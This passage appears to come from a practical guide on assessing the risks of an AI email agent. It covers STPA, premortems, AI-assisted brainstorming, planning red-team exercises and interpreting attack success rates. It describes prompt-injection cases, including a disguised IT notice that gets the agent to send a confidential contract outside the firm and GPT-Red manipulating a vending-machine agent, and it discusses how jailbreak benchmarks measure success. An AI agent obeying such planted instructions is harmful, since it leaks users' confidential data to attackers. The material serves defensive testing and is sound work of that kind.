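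| An unsafe command is given | The user lets the agent send a contract to an address that only looks like the client's |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | The user approves a draft, and the agent then replaces the attachment |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | Permission for "this morning's mail" is still in force a week later |

In the fourth step, the group explains how each unsafe action could happen. The user might approve a false address because the prompt shows only the sender's name, which leaves the user with a wrong process model. A condition in the firm's review record fixes this by requiring the prompt to show the full address. The last row leads to a new requirement that permission must lapse when its task ends, and an engineer can test this requirement.

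Doshi and colleagues want a separate program to enforce such requirements before each of the agent's actions, so that safety doesn't depend on the model following them. The program would block some flows of data, require others, allow harmless ones and ask the user about the rest. The researchers checked a formal model of the calendar agent with Alloy, software that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Alloy quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings under the rules. But the researchers had not yet built the enforcement program, and the rules work only if private data is labeled correctly. They also deliberately chose an agent with one narrow job, which is a much easier case than an agent that answers any email.

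STPA can produce more material than a group can discuss. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a small system with 20 control actions can yield 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA took much less time than older methods, and that in every comparison it found all the scenarios the others found and more. These comparisons deserve some caution because Leveson and Thomas are promoting their own method. For an afternoon review, I would have the engineer draw the diagram beforehand and the group analyse only the few actions that nobody can undo, such as sending and deleting.

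### The premortem

In a premortem, the group assumes that the project has failed and explains why. The facilitator states the failure as a fact: "It is next March, and the firm has withdrawn the email agent after a scandal." Working alone, everyone writes down reasons for ten minutes. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until the lists run out. The group merges duplicates, chooses the reasons it can do something about and assigns someone to deal with each.

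In a premortem, the product manager might write, "Users hated the approval prompts, so we switched them off in June." The personnel officer might write, "Staff stopped reporting harassment by email because a machine was reading it." Neither reason involves an attacker or a faulty part, and a group could easily miss both with the other methods. A premortem also makes pessimism easier to voice, because someone who predicts trouble is answering the facilitator's question rather than opposing a colleague's project. However, nothing directs people to the parts of the system they forgot, so a premortem works best alongside threat modelling or STPA.

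A premortem, in which a group imagines that a failure has already happened and looks for its causes, may well produce a longer list of reasons, but the group still has to check them. Advocates often cite a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington to claim that the method makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying causes. The study does not seem to support so strong a claim, because its experiments appear to have compared the number and kind of reasons people gave for an event without testing whether the reasons were correct. Certainty about the outcome also seems to have mattered more than placing it in the past.

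### What AI assistance adds and what it narrows

Language models can take over some of the tedious work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that they worked through a checklist of unsafe control actions effectively. Three studies from 2026 examine the use of these models to help list risks more broadly.

Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, developed an AI helper for a shared digital whiteboard in five workshops with 28 people, then tested it in ten workshops with 54 people. Teams worked with or without the helper to list benefits, risks and mitigations for either a companion chatbot or a system that allocates donor kidneys. Outside raters with legal or AI engineering experience judged each idea.

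For the chatbot, teams with AI produced 48 per cent more ideas, and raters scored them higher on most measures. For the kidney system, quality improved only in some respects. The paper reports the increase in ideas as 22 per cent, but the counts in its results show about 41 per cent. Most of the extra ideas were benefits and mitigations. The number of risks rose only from 80 to 96 for the chatbot and from 42 to 46 for the kidney system. The ten workshops covered ten combinations of product, brainstorming method and AI help, apparently with one team for each, so some of the difference may come from who was on each team.

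The risks the AI suggested were mostly about what the model could do wrong, while people suggested more risks that affected whole social systems or developed over time. Teams disliked an early version that volunteered ideas every few minutes. They preferred to think first and ask for help when they got stuck, and fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from the AI. One participant said that people who were short of time became "less critical of what the tool said". Chatbot teams that used the AI also ended up less anxious and more willing to recommend the product to a friend. Govers and colleagues count this as an improvement, but in a hazard session it could equally be false reassurance.

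*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) uses some of the same workshop data, so its results are not independent confirmation. In eight workshops at three locations, 45 practitioners identified 244 distinct risks of a companion chatbot. The paper compares these with risks listed by language models that played stakeholders such as parents, regulators and pharmacists and passed ideas to one another. Only 108 of the practitioners' risks (44 per cent) matched any that the models produced.

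The simulated stakeholders scored higher on novelty than a single model. But the comparison used only the matched risks, so it can't show that the simulations found good ideas the practitioners had missed.

A second test with 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, is more useful for planning a session. Five teams started from a list of the practitioners' risks, and six started from an AI-generated list of the same length. Teams with the AI-generated list named an average of 21.1 risks, compared with 15.6 for the others. Both groups named 5.2 immediate consequences, so the whole difference was in later consequences. Teams with the AI-generated list found more socioeconomic and environmental risks (5.6 compared with 2.4) but slightly fewer privacy and security risks (1.0 compared with 1.5). That list could therefore be the worse choice for the email agent, where privacy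 is the main worry. Zhou and colleagues counted and classified these risks but did not report whether they were plausible.

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes software that searches 2,034 past AI incidents for those most relevant to a new product. For an email marketing tool, it retrieved a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while a plain text search returned an incident in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous challenge to a user. In single sessions, 21 people familiar with AI drew plans for assessing a product's risks, then revised them after using RiskLens. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, and one said that the incidents had turned a "gut feeling" into a judgement they could defend.

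The study had no control group and no independent rating of the plans, so the gains may come partly from spending more time on the task. Participants also noticed that the software ignored vulnerable groups, national laws and existing safeguards, and the researchers added 13 such features. Even with these additions, a database of public incidents leaves out unreported ones.

Together, the studies suggest using AI after people have written their own lists, to group duplicates, retrieve past cases and point out possible gaps. The record should mark which entries came from the AI. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI hazard-analysis tool and found hazards in the tool, including unlogged model calls and a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

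### Running the session

Govers and colleagues put four to seven people in each workshop, because smaller groups can limit the range of ideas and people in larger groups spend too long waiting to speak. A larger review can split into groups of that size.

Members should write privately before any discussion, not least because this gives quieter people something to contribute. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, tried a strict form of this in three pilots. Participants wrote down risks or recommendations for an AI system and chose the one they thought most important. They sat in a circle and read their choices aloud without explanation while the others took notes. Each then picked a recommendation from someone else. In the full version, small groups then looked for widely shared points and for isolated views worth keeping.

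Thirteen employees of an Italian company spent four hours on the full version, and the company used the results in developing the internal assistant they had discussed. The other pilots, with 20 researchers and 15 students, lasted 90 minutes each and omitted the last stage. Some of the researchers then worried that marginal views would disappear. One student would have put sustainability first, but the group settled on shared concerns such as privacy. The pilots were small and had no comparison groups, but they suggest that an organiser who is short of time should keep the search for isolated views and cut something else.

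The pilots did not test who should speak first. Starting with the most junior person and ending with the product manager is sensible, since few people will contradict a manager who has just called a risk negligible. Shy students read their written sheets aloud too fast or too quietly, and many of the company's employees reduced what they heard to keywords. The facilitator can solve both problems by collecting the sheets and reading from them.

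A one-page glossary helps a mixed group build a shared vocabulary, but it isn't enough. "Breach" may mean a broken contract to a lawyer and an intrusion to a security engineer. Familiar phrases can also hide that nobody has thought about the case at hand. The researchers in the second pilot tended to write stock terms such as "human in the loop". Govers and colleagues told their teams that "mental health" was too vague a risk for a developer to act on, but that a sycophantic relationship with the chatbot was specific enough. A good rule is to describe every hazard in terms of who does what and who gets hurt.

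When people disagree, the facilitator should find out whether they disagree about a fact or about what matters. If the lawyer scores a leaked letter at 9 for severity and the product manager scores it at 4, the likely reason is that the product manager doesn't know what legal privilege is, and averaging the scores to 6.5 would hide this. The lawyer can explain it, and both can score again. If the lead engineer thinks the agent will rarely obey a hidden instruction and the security engineer expects it to do so often, they need a test rather than more discussion. If they agree on the risk but not on whether overnight replies are worth it, whoever has authority to accept the risk should decide.

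The record should keep each person's scores, their reasons in their own words, and the evidence that would change their mind. For the email agent, one entry might read: "Hidden instruction makes the agent send a file. Severity 9 (lawyer), 8 (product manager, raised from 4 after the lawyer explained privilege). Occurrence 2 (lead engineer), 7 (security engineer). Unresolved. The red team will test it on the first working version."

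## Planning and running a red-team exercise

The lead engineer and the security engineer still disagree about how often the email agent will obey a hidden instruction. A red team can find out once a working version exists, but the firm must first decide what counts as obeying, who will attack the agent, which version they will attack and what they will record.

Three large developers have published accounts of how they make these decisions. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's work with outside specialists. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 exercises that Microsoft's AI Red Team had run by October 2024. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) is a shorter account of a Google team that simulates attackers ranging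 from criminals to hostile states. In each account a company describes its own work, and none compares different ways of running an exercise, so they show what experienced teams do but not necessarily what works best.

### The question and the threat model

If the firm just tells people to break the agent, they will probably attack whatever breaks most easily. Ahmad and colleagues suggest giving each area of testing its own question or starting hypothesis, in the form "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For the email agent, the main question might be whether someone who can only send email can get the agent to send a confidential file outside the firm without the user's approval. This question specifies the attacker, the means and the harm, and testers can answer it in a week.

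Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft recommend starting from the harm and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it, because testers who start from a favourite technique may find an attack that harms nobody. They describe each attack by the system, the actor, the steps taken, the weakness that made it possible and the impact. In one example, similar to the email agent, a scammer sends a message to someone whose assistant summarises email, and a hidden instruction in the message makes the assistant show a malicious link. The weakness is that the model confuses instructions with data, and the impact depends on the link, which might steal the user's data or install malware.

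The actor can also be an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. Microsoft's testers play such users too, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when nobody was trying to get it. In some exercises, testers talked to a chatbot as a bereaved person or as someone considering self-harm. A tester of the email agent could play a manager whose hurried request leads the agent to send a sick note to the whole team by mistake.

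The list of threats will still be too long for the time available. Google's team reads current attack research and checks where the company is adding AI to its products, then drops attacks that are still too theoretical to carry out. Microsoft's team also skips attacks that require abilities the model lacks. For instance, a small model that can't read encoded text can't follow instructions hidden in it. The firm should record which attacks it left out, because a later model may have those abilities.

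The firm also has to choose between assigning testers specific harms to look for and letting them explore. OpenAI gives open-ended instructions when it wants to discover new risks, and fixed topics and threat models when it wants more structured results. Open-ended testing of its image generator DALL-E 3 exposed gaps in its handling of misleading images and self-harm. Testers of GPT-4o's speech mode found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice in its replies, a behavior that a preset list of harms could easily have left out. But exploration can miss the most serious risk if nobody happens to test for it. It makes sense to explore first, before a list has shaped what testers look for, and to assign harms afterwards.

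### Choosing the testers

A developer's employees can start testing early and already know the product. At OpenAI, they usually set the first priorities because they have seen the early test results and know which new capabilities to expect. Outside testers then narrow or widen the plan. They bring knowledge the company lacks, and Ahmad and colleagues argue that their independence makes the results easier to trust. Their independence is limited, however, because the developer usually chooses them and decides how much of their work to publish. They may also have their own interests, since early access to a model can give them a head start in research or business.

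Microsoft relies on a central internal team and adds outsiders where it lacks expertise. Microsoft says the team carried out more than 100 exercises in 2025, about 1.5 times as many as the year before. Over the year covered by its 2026 report, the company also worked with ten firms that have general expertise in AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* argues that some of the expertise needed to test for national security risks exists only in government bodies. A firm testing an email agent doesn't need that expertise and can hire a good security tester for a week.

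In July 2026 Microsoft announced an External Red Team Alliance. According to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, the company gave unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents. NYU (2026) reported that one of the university groups received $25,000 for its existing research on language models. Because the gifts are unrestricted, the researchers can study problems that Microsoft would not commission, but they don't have to test Microsoft's products. For the other half of the alliance, Microsoft is building a network of specialists who can take part in exercises, though it did not say how many had joined.

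The team needs people who know conventional computer security as well as people who know AI. Fabian and Rosenblatt point out that real attackers use whichever route is easiest, so Google's two red teams sometimes work together, with the conventional team breaking into an internal system so that the AI team can attack from there. Microsoft's testers once found that a video application relied on an outdated component, which could have let an attacker reach the company's internal resources by uploading a specially made file. The flaw was not in the AI model, so a team that only knew how to write prompts would probably have missed it.

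Red teams need experts in other subjects at least as much to judge results as to produce them. Microsoft found that a language model could reliably say whether a reply contained hate speech but was less reliable on medicine or cybersecurity, so the team asked specialists. The right specialists depend on the product. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously, while for DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misinformation and biased images. Testers' languages matter too. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, English-only safety training carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. All four have plenty of written text for a model to learn from, so the result may not hold for languages with little.

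Ordinary users are better than security testers at showing how a product fails on a normal working day. An office administrator who handles 80 emails before lunch, for example, will approve prompts faster than a tester would think to. The people who built the agent should be available to answer questions but shouldn't join the team, because they tend to test the cases they designed for.

### The version and the level of access

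Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. The table adds what each would mean for the email agent.

| Version | What testers can learn | What they can't learn | For the email agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without safeguards | What the model is able to do | How the finished product will behave | Usually unavailable to a firm that buys its model |
| Model with some safeguards | Whether trained refusals work, while there is time to change them | How much the rest of the system protects people | A prototype with no approval prompt yet |
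| Model and system safeguards, before release | Whether the defences hold together | Whether monitoring and enforcement work in live use | A release candidate with invented mailboxes |
| Released product | How everything works in the form that users receive | Anything in time to protect the first users | The agent in its pilot department |

Google and Microsoft both prefer to attack whole products. Fabian and Rosenblatt report that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only once a model is part of a product and can take actions or read sensitive information. In one Microsoft exercise, testers found a route to private data that they could not have found by testing the model alone. They got an application to reveal its internal functions, used a planted instruction to make it write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract the data.

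Testing the model alone makes more sense for a company such as OpenAI, whose models go into thousands of products it will never see, or for a buyer choosing between two models. The software firm has already chosen its model, so it should test the agent with its mailbox, file store and approval prompts in place.

Timing involves a similar trade-off. Results from an early version may be obsolete by release, because the developers have added safeguards or the model has become more capable. But developers may be reluctant to make major fixes once they have a release candidate. Microsoft dealt with this for its Phi-3 models by alternating rounds of attack and repair, which also helps to catch repairs that create new problems. A firm that can run only one full exercise should probably test the release candidate and leave at least two weeks before launch. The log should record any change to the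 agent during the exercise, so that the team knows which version each finding applies to.

Testers also need to know how much they will be told. An outsider wouldn't have a diagram of the agent's tools and permissions but may have months to work them out. A team with only a week should get the diagram, because otherwise finding no problems may only mean that the testers ran out of time. Testers rarely need access to the model's internal workings. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often worked as well as, and sometimes better than, mathematical attacks that require such access.

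### The written instructions

OpenAI's instructions to testers can cover the product, its known limits and existing safeguards, the test interface, which risks to focus on, and how to record results. The definition of a failure needs the most care.

In one task of ARIA, a pilot evaluation by the US standards agency NIST, volunteers tried to make a chatbot reveal the plots of television programmes. The instructions, which NIST (2025) published in full, also counted it as a failure if the chatbot withheld harmless information. Without that rule, a chatbot that refused every question would have got a perfect score. The email agent needs a similar rule, because the firm can also lose a client if the agent wrongly blocks a contract on the day of a deadline.

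Even with definitions, reviewers can be unsure whether a system broke its rules. NIST had annotators read 508 conversations from its red-team, field and automated tests. In their initial judgements on whether a chatbot had broken its rules, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times. The firm can reduce this kind of doubt by putting borderline cases in the instructions. One such case is an agent that tells a stranger a grievance file exists but doesn't send it. The personnel officer would call that a serious disclosure, but an engineer might not record it at all.

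The instructions also need rules of engagement, which set out what testers may and may not do. Google allows its team to attack only systems that its parent company fully owns and manages. Testers may not bribe, threaten or coerce anyone, and they use synthetic accounts so that they never touch real customer data.

The test interface affects what people find. Programmers can send thousands of messages through a direct connection to the model, while the ordinary product shows testers what a user would see. OpenAI has used a screen that displays several replies to the same prompt side by side. For the email agent, testers need ordinary email accounts and a live view of the agent's actions, because the agent may send out a file without mentioning it in any reply.

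### The sessions and the log

In a typical session, a tester takes one threat, sends a message, reads the reply and the agent's actions, changes something and tries again. A tester can ask directly, pose as someone with authority, lead up to a request over several messages, plant instructions in a document the agent will read, or use an ordinary security flaw. NIST's *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation*, the briefing for its volunteers, also recommends ambiguous requests and culturally specific references that the developers may not have planned for.

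Fabian and Rosenblatt compare attacks on AI to social engineering, in which an attacker talks a person into breaking a rule. A conventional exploit works the same way every time, but a model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth, so testers need to repeat attempts. When Microsoft's team checked an image generator for gender bias with prompts such as "a secretary" and "a boss", it ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand. Each repeat with the email agent should start from a freshly reset mailbox, since an earlier message may have affected the agent's behaviour.

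It helps to have people work in pairs, with one person attacking and the other watching the agent's actions. The pairs can compare notes at the end of each day. If they compare notes every hour, everyone may soon be copying the first idea that worked.

Google requires a detailed log of everything its testers do. The log protects testers and live systems if someone later asks who did what, and it helps the company's defenders tell the exercise from a real attack. Afterwards, the testers and defenders use it to check which attacks the defenders noticed. A log for the email agent should record the time, the tester, the exact version, the state of the mailbox, the message, every action the agent took and the result. OpenAI's usual format of prompts and replies would not be enough for this agent, and Ahmad and colleagues accept that record-keeping will have to change as models use more tools.

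The log should also include failed attempts, because without them nobody can calculate the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result. After each task, NIST asked its testers how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, how much effort it took and whether they had changed strategy. Software can count attempts much better than testers can, but it can't record effort or strategy, so the testers' answers about those are useful.

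### Severity and handover

A tester who spent a day on an attack is not the best judge of its importance. In ARIA, NIST had separate assessors evaluate the results. A small firm can have the lawyer and the personnel officer rate findings they did not produce.

OpenAI asks for a risk level, such as low, medium or high, and the reasons for it. Microsoft has a company-wide list of categories and severity levels, called a bug bar, so that teams working on different products can rate similar failures the same way. The software firm could define a high-severity finding as one in which a confidential file leaves the company or the agent does something irreversible. The rating should describe the harm and leave out how often the attack works. The log records that rate separately, and combining the two would bring back the problem of multiplied scores.

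Red teams sometimes find behaviour that breaks no existing rule. OpenAI first checks whether one of its policies covers the behaviour. If none does, it decides whether to write a new policy or change how the model should behave. The imitation of users' voices raised a risk of fraud, but it was also not what the product was supposed to do. The email agent might answer condolence messages with a cheerful offer of help, which the firm would want to know about even though no security engineer would report it.

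At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and the product teams develop the fixes. This gives testers less reason to play down a failure, since they won't have to repair it. But the product team may misunderstand a written report and block only the exact message it quotes. Testers can reduce this risk by demonstrating each serious finding to the engineer who will fix it.

Google's team writes up its results as attack narratives, which trace an attack from the first step to the resulting harm. Lawyers and managers can follow these much more easily than a list of prompts. Engineers also need tests they can rerun. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write a larger set of prompts based on those from its testers, then used an automatic classifier to check whether the system refused or safely rewrote requests that broke its policies.

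### People and automated tools

Microsoft now has too many AI products to test entirely by hand. Its free tool, PyRIT, can supply prompts, rewrite them in other forms, run multi-step attacks and score the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues still want people to choose which risks to test, design attacks on whole systems, recognise new kinds of harm and judge whether a reply would make someone uncomfortable.

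OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) explained that automated attackers easily produced many attacks but often repeated known strategies or came up with new ones that didn't work. At the time, OpenAI was experimenting with extra rewards for attacks that differed from earlier attempts.

The company's newer system, GPT-Red, is far more capable. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes a model trained to attack other models, mainly through prompt injection (planted instructions). OpenAI trained the attacker together with a group of defending models. The attacker earned a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders for resisting and still finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. An early version discovered a type of attack that OpenAI considered new, in which the planted text imitates the target's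 reasoning. This is some evidence that automation can do more than repeat what people already know, contrary to a common complaint.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on an internal copy of a published prompt-injection challenge. Both attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios that were not part of GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of the scenarios and the human testers in 13 per cent. However, OpenAI ran the comparison itself and doesn't say how many attempts or how much time each side had. Because the challenge specified the scenarios in advance, the result suggests that GPT-Red is much better than human testers at finding a message that works once someone has chosen the target and the goal. The comparison didn't test whether GPT-Red can work out which goals are worth worrying about.

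GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that manages a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and let it practise on a simulation in which it could see the agent's actions. GPT-Red then used its best attacks on the live agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents, ordering a new item worth more than $100 and offering it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. This is only one small system, but the software firm could use the same method by practising on a replica of its email agent before attacking the live one.

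OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports that the GPT-5.6 Sol model fails on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. A model trained against an attacker should do well against that same attacker, so the figure is weaker evidence of how the model would cope with attackers who use different methods. OpenAI still uses human and third-party testers. Because it keeps GPT-Red to itself to stop criminals from using it, other firms have to rely on tools such as PyRIT.

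For the email agent, people should invent the attacks, and software should vary and repeat the promising ones. People should judge any result that the scoring rule leaves unclear. Even GPT-Red depends on this kind of preparation, since each of its training environments came with a threat model that defined what GPT-Red could control and what counted as success.

### Lessons from two public exercises

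NIST ran ARIA's red-team exercise online in September and October 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that runs AI evaluations. Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. Participants attacked three language models. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe the whole pilot as covering seven applications from five organisations.

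The volunteers tried to extract plot spoilers, to get recipes that broke a user's dietary restrictions, and to make a travel planner state false information with confidence. Each task stood in for a more serious risk. Spoilers, for example, represented private or dangerous information. Organisers can safely recruit strangers for tasks like these because a successful attack does little harm. But developers probably work harder to stop a model from revealing how to make a weapon than from revealing a plot, so a model's score on spoilers is a poor guide to its behaviour on weapons.

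The organisers used ARIA as the qualifying round for a smaller exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security, on 24–26 October 2024. They chose testers from the 30 highest scorers and divided them into two teams. Four model owners had applied to have their products attacked. The targets were office software with generative AI features, such as making videos from text and answering questions about documents.

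Choosing testers by their scores lets in talented people without formal credentials. However, ARIA had asked participants to produce as many failures as they could, so the scoring could favour someone who finds the same easy failure 40 times over someone who finds a single disastrous one.

The CAMLIS testers tried to cause failures in six categories taken from NIST's list of generative AI risks, and they also judged whether the list was a useful guide to red teaming. Other organisers should also ask testers to assess the guidance they are given, because people who have just spent two days working with it know which parts made no sense.

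According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems fail, but the results never came out, reportedly for political reasons. One participant likewise wrote in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the team's report was never published. Outsiders therefore can't tell how serious the failures were or whether anyone fixed them. Before an exercise begins, its organisers should agree in writing who will receive the report, who can delay it and when it will be published.

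Humane Intelligence also ran an exercise with Singapore's media authority in late 2024, online and in person, to look for cultural bias across nine countries and languages. The organisers say the data helped them build new test benchmarks. A small firm can't recruit on that scale, but it can invite one or two of the outsiders who will have to write to its agent.

### One week with the email agent

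The firm has given its red team two weeks. In the plan below, eight people spend the first week attacking a release candidate. The lead engineer then makes repairs, and the team spends the rest of the second week attacking the repaired version. All the mailboxes, clients and files are invented. The exercise leader can stop the test copy at any time.

| Tester | Main job |
|---|---|
| Security tester from another company | Leads the exercise and enforces its rules |
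| Security engineer | Looks for ordinary flaws in permissions and address checks |
| Machine-learning engineer from another product | Plants instructions in messages and files; runs the automated tool |
| Lawyer | Writes imitation privileged letters and judges disclosures |
| Personnel officer | Writes imitation sick notes and grievances; plays a hurried manager |
| Office administrator | Uses the agent for normal work |
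| Account manager from a supplier | Writes to the agent as suppliers and job applicants would |
| Test engineer | Resets mailboxes, keeps the log and repeats attempts |

The supplier's account manager is there because nobody at the design review spoke for people outside the firm.

| Day | Work |
|---|---|
| Monday | Everyone reads the instructions, judges six borderline cases alone and compares answers. The administrator and the personnel officer then use the agent normally while the others watch what it does |
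| Tuesday | Pairs explore freely, with no assigned harms. They compare notes at four o'clock |
| Wednesday | One pair tries to obtain a privileged letter as an outsider. Another poses as colleagues. A third looks for leaks between staff during normal use. The leader and the test engineer check permissions and stored files |
| Thursday | The machine-learning engineer produces variations of the most promising messages. The test engineer runs each one 20 times from a clean mailbox. The others combine weaknesses found on different days |
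| Friday | The lawyer and the personnel officer rate findings that they did not produce. The team writes its report and demonstrates the serious findings to the lead engineer |

The team should report any high-severity finding to the lead engineer on the day it appears. A finding from Wednesday might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | The agent sends a confidential file outside the firm without asking its user |
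| Version | Release candidate 3, with the model and settings recorded in the log |
| Threat | An outsider who can only send email |
| What happened | A message that looked like an internal IT notice asked for a client contract to go to a backup address. The agent sent it and showed no approval prompt |
| Frequency | 13 of 20 attempts from a clean mailbox. The same request from an undisguised stranger worked in 1 of 20 |
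| Severity | High, because nobody can recall the file. Rated by the lawyer |
| Likely cause | The agent decides for itself whether an address is internal, and asks for approval only if it thinks the address is external |
| Suggested repair | A separate program checks the recipient's real address before anything leaves |
| Owner | Lead engineer |
| Retest | Repeat all 40 attempts on the repaired version, then try new disguises |

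In this invented case, the agent had already passed the 200 scripted attempts that the design review required, because the sender in every script had the address and manner of an obvious stranger. Each engineer was partly right. The agent rarely obeyed a stranger, as the lead engineer expected, but it usually obeyed a stranger who seemed to work in IT.

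## Interpreting and reporting red-team results

A message disguised as an internal IT notice got the email agent to disclose a client's contract in 13 of 20 attempts. This proves that release candidate 3 can send a confidential file to an outsider without asking its user. One success would have been enough to prove this, provided someone else could confirm it from the log. But the 13 successes don't show how likely a leak is on an ordinary day, because the team chose that message for its high success rate.

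Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and have no objection to it. They do object when people turn findings into percentages and then compare percentages that measure different things.

### No failures in 300 trials

Finding no failures supports a much weaker conclusion than finding one. Suppose the firm repairs the agent and runs 300 independent trials, and no file gets out. If the agent failed 1 per cent of the time, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. A higher failure rate would make that result less likely, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this bound, though the result is slightly too high for small samples. Twenty clean attempts, as many as the team made with the disguised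 message, would give an upper bound of about 14 per cent.

The bound applies only to the kind of message the trials sampled. The agent resisted all 200 scripted attempts, so it was reasonable to conclude that its failure rate was below 1.5 per cent for messages from obvious strangers. The disguised message then worked 65 per cent of the time. No set of trials can represent adversarial messages in general, because attackers look for a message that works rather than picking one at random. The trials must also be independent. Running ten messages thirty times each gives good estimates for those ten, but very little evidence about how the agent would respond to an eleventh.

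Even a fair sample of ordinary mail can miss a serious problem. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives two reasons: users send different requests from testers, and far more of them. If the agent handles 2,000 emails a day and mishandles one in a thousand, the firm can expect two failures a day, yet 300 trials would find none 74 per cent of the time. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies volume by failure rate, and notes that the expected number of incidents depends on what counts as a failure too.

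### A 1 per cent chance, repeated

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Sending another email takes almost no effort, so a low success rate per attempt offers little protection against a patient attacker.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, without trying to trick it. When they sent each request once, the model refused them all. When they sent each request 100 times, one automated judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and a cruder judge found one for every request, although some of the replies were incoherent.

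The 63 per cent figure assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose instead that one message in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is still 1 per cent, but an attacker who picks one message at random and sends it 100 times has only a 1 per cent chance of succeeding. An attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer than 100 attempts. A report should therefore state whether the testers repeated one message, tried different ones or adapted as they went.

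### Attack success rate

Strictly, an attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed under a stated test set-up, but Chouldechova and colleagues point out that many published rates instead give the share of goals achieved. A goal counts as achieved if any attempt at it worked. If testers make 50 attempts at each of ten goals, and succeed exactly once on five of the goals and never on the others, their success rate is 1 per cent by attempts and 50 per cent by goals.

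Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail the first condition, however many patients took part.

Chouldechova and colleagues found the same mistake in a study of two attacks on a Llama 2 model. One attack scored 89 per cent, based on the most promising of 392 replies to each request, while the other scored 31 per cent, based on a single reply. If each reply has a 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98 per cent of the time. When they repeated plain requests 50 times, with the model set to give highly varied replies, they succeeded on 83 per cent of the requests. In an earlier comparison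 of 17 attack methods, the best had scored 88 per cent against the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but anyone who claims that an attack works should first show that it succeeds more often than repeating the plain request.

The number and arrangement of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, an attack that rewrites the request had a success rate 32 percentage points higher than one that wraps the request in a science-fiction story. After the researchers changed how many replies each attack could use and how the rewriting attack searched, the rewriting attack's success rate was 50 points lower than the other's. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that a single method has many variants, so one success rate is incomplete without the spread across them.

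The choice of prompts matters as much. One widely used set of 160 "harmful" requests includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the set's ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model answered it. A model that helps with the other nine still looks unsafe in the results.

The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate more than anything else. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little written text, such as Zulu. A program that looked for refusal phrases counted the attack as successful in 96.0 per cent of cases, while a language model that checked whether the reply was specific and convincing counted 2.7 per cent. The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

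Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models to eight automated judges and got attack success rates from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent. One judge rated the older model as more vulnerable (4.4 per cent against 1.9), though that gap could be chance, and another rated the newer model as more vulnerable (7.7 against 3.5). A human rater found little difference. The first judge had missed fake news and fake reviews, while the second had flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. These comparisons treat the human labels as a reference point, but the labels came from one of the researchers and could themselves be wrong.

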